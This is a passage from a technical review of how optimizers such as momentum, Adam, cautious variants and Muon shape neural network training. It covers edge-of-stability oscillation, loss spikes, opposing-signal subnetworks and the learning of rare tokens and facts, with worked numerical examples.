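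The cause is easier to see with plain momentum, which doesn't have Adam's division. In this example, n = 10 and β = 0.9, the momentum is a true average, and the ten minibatches repeat in the same order until the cycle settles. The table gives the movement of x in units of the learning rate.

| Steps in the cycle | Minibatch slope | Momentum | Movement | Movement under the cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
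| 1 | +10 | 0.69 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| 2 to 5 | −1 each | 0.52 falling to 0.11 | −1.23 | 0 |
| 6 to 10 | −1 each | −0.003 falling to −0.35 | +0.92 | +0.92 |
| Whole cycle | +1 in total | | −1.00 | +0.23 |

Ordinary momentum moves x in the right direction because it gives all gradients equal weight in the long run. The cautious rule makes the weights unequal. On steps 2 to 5, momentum from the large gradient would still decrease x, but the latest minibatch has a slope of −1, so the rule cancels the move. Once the momentum turns negative, it has the same sign as the small gradients, and the rule applies the update. The rule therefore removes most of the large gradient's effect but less of the small gradients' effect, and x increases.

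The moves on steps 2 to 5 go uphill on the latest minibatch's loss but downhill on the shared loss. Cancelling them gives less weight to rare examples with large gradients, which is the same kind of bias that Adam's division causes. Agreement between the move and the latest gradient varies by parameter, so the weight given to each example can also differ between parameters. A rule meant to prevent uphill moves can therefore bring the optimizer closer to following a separate objective for each parameter.

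Chang and Yuan's remedy, MGUP, ranks parameters by the product of their proposed update and their latest gradient. By default, it doubles the step for the top half and halves it for the rest rather than setting it to zero. They prove that MGUP with Adam converges under standard assumptions if weight decay is off. In one of their two theorems, β₁ approaches one during training, so the momentum comes close to the true gradient and multiplying it by any positive number changes only the step's size.

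With a fixed β₁, a small positive step may not be enough. If the rule in the table kept a fraction γ of every cancelled move, x would move in the right direction only if γ were above about 0.19.

Their experiments are less clear than the counterexample. When they trained a small image model, Cautious AdamW gradually fell behind AdamW. It also had a lower average score when they fine-tuned a language model on seven language tasks, with 83.7 against AdamW's 84.7. But the cautious rule raised Muon's average on the same tasks from 81.7 to 84.0. They also varied the factor that multiplies the lower-ranked steps from 0 to 0.9 on a model with 71 million parameters, and larger values generally gave better results.

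This suggests that these moves are useful, but larger factors also raise the average learning rate. MGUP's default settings raise it by 25 percent. The MGUP experiments on the 71-million-parameter model used a single base learning rate of 0.0003, far below the best value for AdamW in the experiments of Liang and colleagues. Some of MGUP's reported 1.6-fold speed-up over AdamW may therefore come from larger steps.

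### Training without the steepest directions

*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) sorts the parts of an update by curvature, whereas the cautious rule sorts them by sign. In networks that classify inputs into k classes, the loss usually curves far more steeply along k directions than along the rest. Earlier researchers noticed that minibatch training soon reaches points where nearly all of the gradient lies along these k directions, which suggested that training might need only them.

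Song and colleagues tested this on a simple network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for small photographs and a transformer for sentence sentiment, each with 1,000 or 5,000 training examples. They ran plain minibatch gradient descent until at least 95 percent of the gradient's length lay in the steep directions. From then on they removed part of every update, recomputing the steep directions at each step.

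Keeping only the steep part of the update stopped the loss from falling, and in the long run the loss rose slightly. When the steep part was removed instead, the loss fell as fast as with the full update. The convolutional network's accuracy was about 53 percent at the time of the change, so this was not just an effect of training being nearly finished.

Minibatch noise explains the result. Switching to full-batch gradients reduced the share of the gradient in steep directions to almost zero, and switching back restored it immediately. The paper compares the loss to a narrow valley with a gently sloping floor. Noise keeps pushing the parameters slightly up the walls, which are so steep that most of the gradient points back towards the floor. Progress comes from the small part of the gradient that points along the valley.

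Their simplest model has two parameters and the loss ½(1000x² + y²). At x = 0.01 and y = 0.5, the slopes are 10 and 0.5, so about 99.9 percent of the gradient's length lies along x. The two minibatches in the model add +100xy and −100xy to the loss. With the learning rate they use, 0.0001, x soon settles into a steady jitter. The average change in the loss per step then consists of:

| Source | Change in loss |
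|---|---|
| First-order contribution of x | −0.0526 y² |
| Second-order contribution of x | +0.0526 y² |
| First-order contribution of y | −0.0001 y² |

Only y makes lasting progress, while x undoes the damage that noise keeps causing. Yet to first order, x seems to contribute about 500 times as much as y. The sum of a component's slope times its movement can therefore be large and negative even if the component does nothing to improve the network.

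### Momentum and Adam in steep and flat directions

Training also stalled with momentum and with Adam when Song and colleagues kept only the part of the update along the steep directions. They measured how these optimizers divide their movement between the steep directions and the rest by computing an effective learning rate for each set. This is the learning rate that plain gradient descent would need to achieve the same first-order decrease in the loss within that set. A negative value means that the movement in those directions increases the loss to first order.

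They measured these rates for the transformer over its first 1,000 steps, using full-batch gradients. The table gives the averages over those steps, with the standard deviation in brackets for the steep directions.

| Optimizer | Steep directions | All other directions |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 0.0100 (0) | 0.0100 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0070 (0.0232) | 0.0828 |
| Adam without momentum | 0.0325 (0.0054) | 0.4672 |
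| Adam with momentum | 0.0004 (0.0101) | 2.6639 |

Momentum made movement in the flatter directions about eight times faster, close to the theoretical factor of 1/(1 − β) = 10 for a slowly changing gradient. In the steep directions, it lowered the average rate and made the rate much more variable. If the values were normally distributed, the steep part of the step would have gone uphill on about 38 percent of steps under gradient descent with momentum and about 48 percent under Adam with momentum.

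Unlike the 45 percent figure for cautious optimizers, these estimates refer to the exact gradient of the training loss. They imply real uphill movement, but it looks like the oscillation that the energy argument describes, and it didn't prevent fast training. Across the experiments, training was faster when the effective learning rate in the flatter directions was higher.

The part of the update along high-curvature directions still affects the path of training. Song and colleagues found that the largest curvature rose faster when they removed this part and fell when they kept only this part. These tests used very small datasets, and gains in training loss may not carry over to new data.

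Each steep direction can involve every parameter in the network, and the directions change during training, so they aren't a component with a fixed group of parameters. The projections can show that one part of the movement isn't needed to lower the loss, but the same neuron or circuit may contribute to both that part and the rest.

### Removing parts of Adam

Removing momentum altogether is a more drastic way to eliminate disagreement with the latest gradient. Orvieto and Gower did this while comparing Adam with simpler optimizers. They trained language models with 160 million parameters on 3.2 billion tokens and used 582 full training runs to tune the settings. The table gives the average perplexity over three random starting points.

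| Optimizer | Momentum | Treatment of step size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Yes | Divides by √v | 21.86 |
| Signed momentum | Yes | Takes the sign of m | 23.23 |
| RMSprop | No | Divides by √v | 27.04 |
| Gradient descent, clipped per parameter | Yes | Caps each parameter's move | 33.40 |
| Sign descent | No | Takes the sign of g | 36.78 |
| Gradient descent, clipped as a whole | Yes | Caps the length of the gradient | 37.76 |
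| Gradient descent | Yes | None | 53.62 |

The two methods without momentum do much worse than their counterparts with it. Adding momentum lowers perplexity from 27.04 to 21.86 for RMSprop and from 36.78 to 23.23 for sign descent. In this setting, momentum's benefits to the network as a whole therefore outweigh any harm from its uphill moves. The comparison can't measure the harm and the benefits separately, because removing momentum removes both the uphill moves and the averaging of minibatch noise.

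Orvieto and Gower found that taking the sign of each gradient and then averaging the signs did worse than averaging the gradients and then taking the sign. This fits the counterexample to cautious optimizers, where a rule that depends on the latest gradient's sign distorts the average.

Clipping the whole gradient multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same factor, so it doesn't change the gradient's direction within a single minibatch. Clipping alone closes about half of the perplexity gap between gradient descent and Adam. Signed momentum closes 96 percent of the gap, but Adam reaches the same perplexity as signed momentum with three quarters of the training budget.

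These results show how much the parts of Adam affect the whole network's loss. Every run changes the update rule for nearly all parameters at once, and perplexity doesn't measure whether some component grew at the expense of others.

### Equal decay rates

Orvieto and Gower also found that Adam needs only one decay rate. Setting β₁ equal to β₂ gave a perplexity within 0.3 points of the best at every batch size they tested. It also worked well in a model with 410 million parameters, where the common choice of β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.95 was clearly worse than the best settings.

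Equal decay rates make Adam's step easier to interpret. Both averages then weight past gradients in the same way, so after the start of training v − m² is simply the variance s² of recent gradients. If ε is negligible, Adam's step becomes

Δθ = −η m / √(m² + s²)

If the average gradient is a tenth as large as its standard deviation, Adam moves by about 0.1η, while signed momentum moves by the full η. Adam therefore already takes gradually smaller steps as noise grows relative to the average gradient, without relying on the latest gradient being correct.

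Equal decay rates also remove most of the change to the loss that Cattaneo and Shigida derived for full-batch Adam, because its main coefficient is then zero. Adam performs about as well or better with equal rates, so its success probably doesn't depend on that change.

Fernández-Hernández, Pérez-Corral and colleagues (2026), in *Why Adam Works Better with β1 = β2*, offer an explanation based on the scale of the gradient. If τ₁ and τ₂ are the lengths of the two memories in steps, they prove that Adam's update is approximately

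sign(g) × (1 + (τ₂ − τ₁)δ)

where δ is the relative change in the gradient's size per step. This is the effect of Adam's two memories described earlier. With decay rates of 0.9 and 0.95, a gradient that shrinks by 1 percent per step makes Adam's steps about 10 percent shorter. With equal rates this effect disappears to first order. In tests on language and image models, the length of the update varied more smoothly when the rates were equal.

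The theorem assumes that each parameter's gradient changes slowly and keeps its sign. It therefore explains how Adam adjusts its step sizes, but does not cover the steps just after a gradient changes sign, when momentum can move the parameter in the direction that increases the loss.

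## Observations of training while the loss rises

The loss also rises during ordinary training, with an unaltered update rule. In most of the cases below, the steps that raise it go downhill to first order but are too long, so they carry the parameters past the bottom of a valley and up the other side.

### Overshooting and the edge of stability

The first-order sum leaves out curvature. For gradient descent along one direction with slope g and curvature S, adding the second-order term gives

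ΔL ≈ −ηg² + ½Sη²g² = −ηg²(1 − ½ηS)

On the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature, a gradient descent step with learning rate η multiplies x by 1 − ηS. The step lowers the loss if S is below 2/η and raises it if S is above. With a learning rate of 0.01, the limit is 200. At a curvature of 210, the multiplier is −1.1, so x changes sign at every step and its magnitude grows about 117-fold in 50 steps, even though each step goes against the current slope.

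In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021), Cohen, Kaur and colleagues found that training can work even though the curvature usually doesn't stay below the limit. They trained a small network on 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using exact gradients and a learning rate of 0.01. The sharpness, the largest curvature in any direction, rose until it reached 200, the limit for that learning rate. The parameters then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, and about 215 steps later the loss spiked.

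Training didn't diverge, though. The sharpness stayed at or just above 200 for the rest of the run, while the loss fluctuated over short periods but fell overall. Cohen and colleagues call this regime the edge of stability and found it across a range of architectures. Training with heavy-ball momentum behaves the same way, with a sharpness limit of (2 + 2β)/η. A small enough learning rate avoids the regime but slows training. In one comparison, a run that never reached the limit took 3,700 steps, compared with 1,000 for a run with a larger learning rate.

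### How the oscillation limits itself

A bowl with fixed curvature would send the parameters off to infinity, so something must lower the curvature. Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how this happens, building on earlier work by Damian and others. Suppose the parameters are a distance x from their average position, along the sharpest direction u. The gradient there is approximately

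(gradient at the average position) + xSu + ½x²∇S

where ∇S is the gradient of the sharpness. The middle term changes sign with x, so it averages out. The last term has the same sign on both sides of the valley, so the oscillation steadily pushes the parameters towards lower sharpness. The average path therefore follows the gradient of the loss plus a penalty on sharpness. The weight of the penalty is ½σ², where σ² is the average of x².

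Suppose that raising a parameter y lowers the loss by 0.01 per unit but also raises the curvature in another direction, x, by one per unit. While x oscillates with variance σ², the average slope for y is −0.01 + ½σ². Once the curvature reaches the limit, the oscillation grows until σ² is about 0.02, and y then stops rising on average. The slope for y at the centre of the oscillation is still −0.01, so y has stopped short of where the original loss alone would take it.

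This effect can last for the rest of training, far longer than momentum's memory. But at any moment the penalty is the gradient of one function of all the parameters, so the parameters share the changed objective. The effect also limits components that increase sharpness, and plain gradient descent produces it without momentum or Adam.

The derivation is informal, but the predicted paths stay close to those of real networks in full-batch training. The predictions get worse at large learning rates and after large loss spikes. Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss along the averaged path never rises. When one direction oscillates, the average loss at the actual positions is higher than the loss on the averaged path by σ²/η, where σ² is the variance of the oscillation and η is the learning rate. This excess comes from bouncing between the valley walls, which fits the projection experiments,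 in which training needed only the part of the update along the valley.

### The limit for Adam

Adam's limit differs because Adam averages its gradients and divides by √v. Hold v fixed and take one parameter whose slope at x is Sx. At the limit, x changes sign at every step and keeps its size, so the gradients alternate and the average cancels most of them. The momentum alternates as well, so its old value is minus its new value m:

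m = −β₁m + (1 − β₁)Sx

This gives m = Sx(1 − β₁)/(1 + β₁). For the step to take x exactly to −x, ηm/√v must equal 2x, and therefore

S/√v = (2/η) × (1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁)

For β₁ = 0.9 the limit is 38/η, which is 19 times the limit without momentum. It is also ten times the heavy-ball limit, because heavy-ball momentum sums gradients instead of averaging them.

*Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (Cohen, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) derives the same limit and tests it by measuring the preconditioned sharpness, the largest curvature after Adam's rescaling. In full-batch training on CIFAR-10, this quantity settled close to 38/η at every learning rate in the main experiment. It also settled near the predicted limits for other values of β₁ and β₂ and for other adaptive optimizers, although it sometimes levelled off lower at extremely small learning rates. When an image network was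 trained with minibatches on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, the preconditioned sharpness stayed below the limit, and it was further below when the minibatches were smaller.

The sharpest direction may carry almost no gradient, so it isn't always the one that matters. Fong and Yang (2026), in *Adam at the Edge of Stability*, therefore measure the curvature along the preconditioned gradient. They call this the active curvature and scale it so that its limit is 2. It stayed near 2 whenever Adam trained at the edge of stability, even where the preconditioned sharpness was far above its own limit. By their exact test for Adam without momentum, a step raises the loss if and only if a weighted average of the scaled curvature along that step exceeds 2.

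They explain the balance as a feedback loop through v. Above the limit, the oscillation grows and produces larger gradients, which raise v and shorten the steps. Below it, the gradients shrink, v decays and the steps lengthen again. Their proofs with momentum cover only simple quadratic losses, but they observed the predicted behaviour in many networks. In full-batch training of the language model GPT-2 medium on 64 fixed text sequences, consecutive gradients pointed in nearly opposite directions for long stretches. In their experiments, the loss halfway between consecutive positions was smoother and typically lower than at the positions.

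These oscillations differ from the delayed response that makes momentum move uphill. In the alternating pattern above, each step undoes the previous step's movement across the valley, but m always has the same sign as the current gradient. Every step therefore goes downhill to first order, and a cautious optimizer would not cancel any of them.

Adam can differ from gradient descent in one lasting way. Instability keeps the network out of sharply curved regions under gradient descent, but under Adam, especially at small learning rates, the growing gradients can raise v until the steps are stable again, and the network then continues into regions of higher curvature. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) suggests that this ability to enter sharper regions, together with the higher limit from momentum, may explain why Adam is so forgiving.

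A component that sharpens the loss could therefore persist under Adam when gradient descent would have weakened it. This would require only that Adam apply less of the extra pressure against sharpness. The component would still depend on the shared gradient for its growth, so its survival would not be independent gain. Adam may also keep some of that pressure, since Cohen and colleagues find in their central-flow analysis that the oscillations of Adam without momentum also steer it towards lower curvature.

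### A subnetwork that grows and shrinks

Most of this work follows directions that involve every parameter, so it is hard to tell whether a recognisable component gains. In *Outliers with Opposing Signals Have an Outsized Effect on Neural Network Optimization*, Rosenfeld and Risteski (2024) come closer to showing this by following how the network has learned to use particular features of its input.

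Researchers trained ResNet-18, an image network, on CIFAR-10 using full-batch gradient descent and recorded the loss on every training image. At a given step, they picked out the images whose loss had risen or fallen the most and sorted them by eye into groups with a common feature. The groups often came in opposing pairs. One pair was planes and other objects, both against a blue sky. Another was cars and trucks with visible wheels and headlights.

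A network that can't yet recognise a plane can still lower its loss by associating sky with planes. Rosenfeld and Risteski call the connections that make this association the "sky = plane" subnetwork, which they define by its effect and not as a fixed list of parameters. During training, one step strengthens the association and the next reverses it, and the swings grow. When the loss on images of planes with sky falls, the loss on other sky images rises, and vice versa.

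A simplified calculation shows why these swings can be hard to see in the total loss. Suppose half of the sky images are planes, and let z be the score the network adds for "plane" when it detects sky. The loss is the usual one for two classes.

| Score z | Loss on planes | Loss on other sky images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| +2 | 0.13 | 2.13 | 1.13 |
| −2 | 2.13 | 0.13 | 1.13 |

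If sky images make up 2 percent of the data, a swing to +2 or −2 raises the total loss by less than 0.01. The loss on the sky images changes far more, and once the swings are large enough, the total loss spikes too. Rosenfeld and Risteski also found that the loss rose on about half of all training images at every step, so smaller swings of this kind seem to affect the whole dataset.

### What ends the growth

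To measure the subnetwork more directly, Rosenfeld and Risteski passed a plain block of sky colour through the network during training. They tracked each class's probability and the norm of the network's internal features, which shows how strongly the network responds to the colour. The norm rose rapidly, then the predictions swung between "plane" and other classes, and finally the norm declined slowly as the network came to rely on other features.

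The same simplified example shows how overshooting can cause the decline. Write the score as z = wa, where a is the strength of the sky feature and w is the weight from that feature to "plane". At z = +2, the slope of the loss with respect to z is 0.88 for the images with the wrong prediction and −0.12 for the others, so the average is +0.38. At z = −2 the average is −0.38. The slope with respect to a is w times the slope with respect to z. With a = 2 and w = ±1, it is +0.38 on both sides, because w and z change sign together. Gradient descent therefore swings w back and forth but reduces a every time. Since the curvature along w is proportional to a², this is also an example of the penalty on sharpness.

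Rosenfeld and Risteski found support for this explanation when they trained another image network, VGG-11, with a learning rate small enough to nearly eliminate overshooting. Until training reached the edge of stability, the network's features developed much as they did with an ordinary learning rate. After that point, the feature norm slowly decayed with the ordinary rate but kept growing with the small one. Overshooting thus reduced the network's reliance on sky, which persisted when training followed the shared gradient more closely.

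Rosenfeld and Risteski's theoretical model includes a case that looks more like independent gain. In this case, a two-layer linear network receives an opposing signal that has no overall value, so the loss is lowest when the weights on that signal are zero. Training first shrinks these weights, but then the rest of the network becomes more sensitive to them and the curvature rises. If the learning rate is large enough, the weights start to oscillate across zero with growing size, which reintroduces the signal. Rosenfeld and Risteski prove the rise in curvature and show the oscillation in simulations. They point to a similar return of the sky feature around step 3,000 in ResNet-18.

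The length of the steps makes this component grow for a time, even though the loss would be lower without it. However, this growth also appears under plain gradient descent, so it isn't evidence against momentum or Adam. The sky feature's gain didn't last in ResNet-18, where its norm later declined. The evidence for what happened inside the network is indirect, since Rosenfeld and Risteski tracked features and predictions but didn't remove the subnetwork to test its effect.

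The paired swings also appeared with minibatches of 128 images, but less regularly, because not every minibatch balances the two groups. In a small network trained with minibatches, Adam moved smoothly along one side of the valley instead of bouncing between the walls. Rosenfeld and Risteski attribute this partly to shorter steps in sharply curved directions. The full sky measurements used gradient descent, so they don't show how long such a subnetwork would last under Adam.

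### Loss spikes under Adam

The feedback through v is slow when β₂ is close to one. *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) traces loss spikes to this delay. While gradients are small, v decays and Adam's steps lengthen relative to the gradient. Once the preconditioned curvature passes the limit, the gradients grow again, but v can keep falling because it still consists mostly of older, smaller values. The paper divides a spike into five stages and reports the same mechanism in networks from small ones to large transformers.

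Suppose Adam, with no momentum and β₂ = 0.999, is minimizing the loss ½x², and v has fallen until each step multiplies x by −1.1. If the gradient's magnitude starts at a thousandth of √v, it takes about 57 steps to reach √v. By then the loss has risen a millionfold, but v is about 5 percent lower than at the start. After this, v rises, but |x| keeps growing for about 15 more steps before the steps are short enough to be stable.

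At its peak, x is only about 2.4 learning rates from the minimum. It then shrinks until v has decayed enough for the cycle to start again. The loss rises by a factor of over 20 million from its very low starting value, but the rise produces no lasting improvement in the parameter.

The shape of the loss also affects whether Adam spikes. In *Towards Understanding Adam Convergence on Highly Degenerate Polynomials*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared ½x² with flatter losses such as ¼x⁴. On ½x² the curvature is constant, so the ratio of curvature to √v keeps rising as v decays, causing spikes. On ¼x⁴ the curvature shrinks as x approaches zero. With suitable decay rates, it shrinks in step with √v, so the ratio settles below the limit and Adam converges without spikes. Other decay rates produce spikes or oscillation like that of sign descent.

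The delay in v is useful here, because Adam's effective learning rate grows as the gradient vanishes. When Adam minimizes ¼x⁴, each step eventually multiplies x by β₂^(1/4). With β₂ = 0.999, 100,000 steps at that rate would shrink x by a factor of about 70 billion. In the same number of steps, gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.001 would only take x from 1 to about 0.07. Bai and colleagues set ε to zero, but in practice ε would eventually end the speed-up. Until then, the speed-up adds to Adam's advantage in removing slightly harmful components.

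Spikes in real networks can have lasting effects that can't occur in the bowl. In Cohen and colleagues' experiments with full-batch Adam at a larger learning rate, some instabilities ended when the network moved to a region with lower curvature in many directions. Components may then differ permanently from what they would have been without the spike. But such a jump tends to end in a region where the steps are stable, and these experiments give no evidence that it favours a particular component.

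### Updates unrelated to the gradient in large models

In the most serious failures, training doesn't recover. *A Theory on Adam Instability in Large-Scale Machine Learning* describes divergence in training language models, using runs of models with 7, 30, 65 and 546 billion parameters. In it, Igor Molybog and colleagues at Meta argue that Adam can enter a state where its updates are large and essentially uncorrelated with the direction of descent. They expect this more often in deep models trained with large minibatches.

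An uncorrelated update differs from one that systematically opposes the gradient. In a space with 546 billion dimensions, the cosine of the angle between a random direction and the gradient typically has a magnitude of about one in a million, so the first-order change in the loss is tiny relative to the size of the step and is as likely to be negative as positive. The loss rises mainly because of the second-order term, which grows with the square of the step size and is positive wherever the curvature along the step is positive.

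In this state, the update loses its usual link to the shared gradient across much of the network at once. A component could grow by chance in such an update, but nothing in the proposed mechanism would make it grow consistently. The theory covers the divergence of the whole model, so it doesn't show whether some components are larger after a milder episode than before it.

### When the loss itself changes

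In all these cases the loss is one fixed function. But in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the rewards its actions bring, the loss can change during training. For example, many methods train a network to predict future rewards using targets from an older copy of the same network. Each update to the copy changes the loss, but Adam's averages still contain gradients of the old loss.

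Old momentum soon fades, but if the new gradients are much smaller than the old ones, Adam's running average of squared gradients (v) can keep its updates small for thousands of steps, as it can after any period of large gradients. A component that helped under the old loss but is slightly harmful under the new one could then survive far longer than it would if the optimizer's averages had been reset.

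If the new gradients are much larger, the steps are too long instead. Suppose a parameter's gradient has been close to zero for a long time and then jumps to a large constant value. With β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999, Adam's steps grow to about 6.6 times the learning rate after a dozen steps, because m adapts faster than v. With β₂ = 0.95, they reach only 1.1 times the learning rate. The direction is correct for the new loss, but the longer steps are more likely to overshoot.

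Resetting both averages and the step counter removes the old information. A constant new gradient then moves the parameter by about one learning rate per step, given the usual correction for averages that start at zero. In 2023 Kavosh Asadi, Rasool Fakoor and Shoham Sabach found that resetting the optimizer each time the target changed improved the performance of Rainbow, a reinforcement learning method that plays Atari video games. This suggests that the old averages had been harming training.

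The comparison measures game performance, so it can't show whether the old averages protected a particular component. After a single change of loss, any such protection fades as v adapts, so it wouldn't count as independent gain. If the loss keeps changing before v can adapt, the protection could last much longer. Testing this would require tracking a component that the new loss should remove, with and without resetting the averages, over many changes of target.

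## Comparisons of networks trained with different optimizers

With rescaling, every parameter still moves downhill, but the parameters' relative speeds change. Training usually ends after a set number of steps, so a component that grows slowly may still be weak in the finished network. In some problems, the difference remains no matter how long training continues.

### Two features that grow at different speeds

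Take two features whose strengths a and b start at 0 and should both reach 1. The loss is

L = ½ × 0.99 (1 − a)² + ½ × 0.01 (1 − b)²

as if the first feature mattered in 99 percent of the examples and the second in the rest. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, the features grow as

a = 1 − e^(−0.99t) and b = 1 − e^(−0.01t)

After 5 units of time, feature a is 0.993 and feature b is only 0.049, although the loss has fallen by 99 percent. Feature b takes 495 units to reach 0.993. A larger learning rate can't close the gap, because a diverges if the rate is above about 2. Sign descent moves both features by the same amount at each step, so they reach 1 together.

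Sign descent has greatly increased b relative to a, but this isn't independent gain, because the loss keeps falling as b increases to 1. Feature a also reaches its target, and gradient flow would eventually have brought b to the same value.

The difference becomes permanent if either feature can produce the target output. Suppose the network's output is a + 0.1b, the target is 1, the loss is ½(1 − a − 0.1b)², and a and b both start at 0. The slope for b is a tenth of the slope for a, so gradient flow moves b a tenth as far and stops at a = 0.990 and b = 0.099. Sign descent moves them equally and stops at 0.909 for both. The loss is zero in both cases, so no gradient remains to change either result. But the second feature supplies 1 percent of the output after gradient flow and 9 percent after sign descent, which would matter if the first feature were missing from new data.

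### Rare words

Language has many features like b, because most words are rare. In *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024) trained the small version of GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. They sorted the 50,608 tokens in its vocabulary by frequency and split them into ten groups, each covering about a tenth of the data. Adam reduced the loss in every group, while minibatch gradient descent reduced it for common tokens but hardly at all for rare ones. After 15,000 steps of gradient descent, the loss on the rarest group was still higher than before training. They saw the same pattern on text held out from training.

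The loss on a token can rise above its starting value because the predicted probabilities must add up to one. An untrained network gives each token a probability of about 1 in 50,000, for a loss of 10.8. If it then learns only how common each token is, a token that occurs once in ten million words has a loss of 16.1, even though the average loss has fallen. Plain gradient descent can therefore make a network temporarily worse on some examples while it improves overall.

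Rare words might be harder to learn for reasons other than their rarity, so Kunstner and colleagues also created an artificial imbalance in image data. They took about 50,000 images of handwritten digits in ten classes and added about as many copies marked with barcodes, which formed 10,240 new classes of five images each. On the combined data, full-batch gradient descent made almost no progress on the barcoded half, while Adam made progress on both halves. On the barcoded images alone, where all classes are equally common, both methods reached negligible error within 200 steps. This rules out the barcodes themselves as the cause of gradient descent's difficulty, and the use of full batches rules out minibatch noise.

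Sign descent behaved much like Adam in these experiments. Gradient descent with every step rescaled to a standard length still learned common classes faster, so the advantage of Adam and sign descent comes mainly from the direction of their steps. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss also helped gradient descent. Kunstner and colleagues prove that, in a simple model where each class has its own input direction, the loss on a class with frequency π falls in proportion to 1/(πt) under gradient flow, where t is training time, so a class a thousand times rarer takes about a thousand times as long to reach the same loss. Under sign descent, the loss falls exponentially at a rate that doesn't depend on frequency.

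Gradient descent eventually fit every class in the linear experiments. The paper also shows that imbalance alone doesn't slow it down, since it can fit all classes quickly if each example's input is at right angles to all the others. The experiments support the claim that the optimizer changes the order in which a network learns, and in a run of limited length that order can determine what the network learns at all.

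Adam can favor rare words even though, as described earlier, it gives rare, large gradients too little weight. A parameter used mainly for a rare word has small gradients on average, and Adam enlarges its steps relative to those of other parameters. The underweighting occurs within a single parameter that receives opposing gradients from common and rare examples. The same rare word could therefore benefit from faster growth and still end up with a predicted probability that is slightly too low.

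### Rare facts under Muon

Muon equalises patterns in a weight matrix instead of individual weights, which could help with rare facts that share weights with common ones. A simple model of how a network stores facts is a matrix W that turns a vector s, representing a question, into a vector o, representing the answer. If fact k has frequency pₖ and the loss is the average of ½|Wsₖ − oₖ|², the negative gradient at W = 0 is

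p₁o₁s₁ᵀ + p₂o₂s₂ᵀ + …

If the question vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other, and the same holds for the answer vectors, each fact is a separate pattern in the gradient, with a strength equal to the fact's frequency. Muon sets all these strengths to one, so it stores common and rare facts at the same rate.

How quickly Adam learns a rare fact depends on how the network encodes it. Suppose two facts have frequencies 0.8 and 0.2, and each uses the same vector for its question and answer, (1, 1)/√2 for the first fact and (1, −1)/√2 for the second. The negative gradient then has rows (0.5, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.5). All four entries are positive, so sign descent increases all four weights equally, which strengthens only the common fact. It starts to learn the rare fact only when the common one is three-quarters learned. If the vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, each fact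 would have its own weight, and sign descent would learn both at the same rate. Muon learns both at the same rate with either encoding.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, prove a similar result for many facts and the usual loss for language models. After a single step large enough to fit the best-learned fact almost perfectly, Muon fits the worst-learned fact almost as well, for any encoding with perpendicular vectors. Sign descent does the same for some of these encodings, but for others the probability of the right answer to the worst-learned fact goes to zero as the number of facts grows. They checked the assumption of perpendicular vectors in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and found that it was close to true on average for 3,000 facts.

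They also trained a language model with 160 million parameters to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people. A few of these people appeared very often in the training data, and most appeared rarely. Muon, Adam and gradient descent with momentum all reached nearly perfect accuracy on the people who appeared often. On those who appeared rarely, Adam did better than gradient descent, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

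Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the network benefit from Muon by training a model of the same size on web text and using Muon for only some of its matrices. The table gives the loss on held-out text after 10,000 steps for the version with a standard feed-forward layer.

| Matrices trained with Muon | Loss |
|---|---|
| None (Adam throughout) | 3.924 |
| Attention queries and keys | 3.893 |
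| Attention values and outputs | 3.764 |
| Attention values and outputs, feed-forward layers | 3.586 |
| All attention and feed-forward matrices | 3.565 |

Using Muon for the value, output and feed-forward matrices gave 94 percent of the full improvement. Earlier research had found that networks store facts mainly in these matrices, which fits the explanation. In Wang and colleagues' experiment on invented people, Muon also helped far more with rare people when applied to these matrices than when applied only to queries and keys. The total gap on web text is very large for a change of optimizer, so part of it may come from a poorly tuned Adam baseline. That would make the size of Muon's advantage less certain than which matrices produce it.

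### Simple and richer features

In the example with a + 0.1b, two features competed to explain the same data. Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of competition in small networks in *The Rich and the Simple*. In one experiment, they trained networks to tell the digit 0 from the digits 1 and 2. Every 0 in the training data had a red patch in the corner and every 1 or 2 had a green one, so the patch alone was enough to fit the data. They then swapped the colours at test time. The network trained with minibatch gradient descent reached 66.6 percent accuracy and the one trained with Adam reached 86 percent, so the Adam-trained network relied more on the digits.

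Another dataset, Dominoes, places a digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The photograph always determines the right answer, and the digit corresponds to that answer 95 percent of the time. Vasudeva and colleagues divided the test images into four groups by digit and vehicle and reported accuracy on the worst group.

| Test on Dominoes | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.8% | 14.2% |
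| Digit blacked out | 1.7% | 20.6% |
| Original images, after retraining the last layer on balanced data | 71.0% | 84.7% |

Both networks did far worse than guessing on the original images, so Adam didn't remove the reliance on digits. But both had high accuracy after their last layers were retrained, so they had learned a lot about vehicles, even though what they learned had little influence on their original outputs.

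Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the optimizer can cause such a difference in a two-layer network with two useful inputs, one of which is enough for a simple straight-line rule. Gradient flow leads every neuron to use only that input, while sign descent leads some neurons to use both equally and produces a bend in the boundary between the classes that brings it closer to the best possible one. With a finite sample, Adam's advantage in test accuracy was only 0.32 percentage points at a similar training loss, but the difference was much larger in the tests with misleading features.

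They caution that richer features aren't always better, since a bias towards simple rules can help on new data that resembles the training data. The weight on the second input grows under sign descent because using that input lowers the shared loss, just as b grew in the earlier example.

### What a different solution can establish

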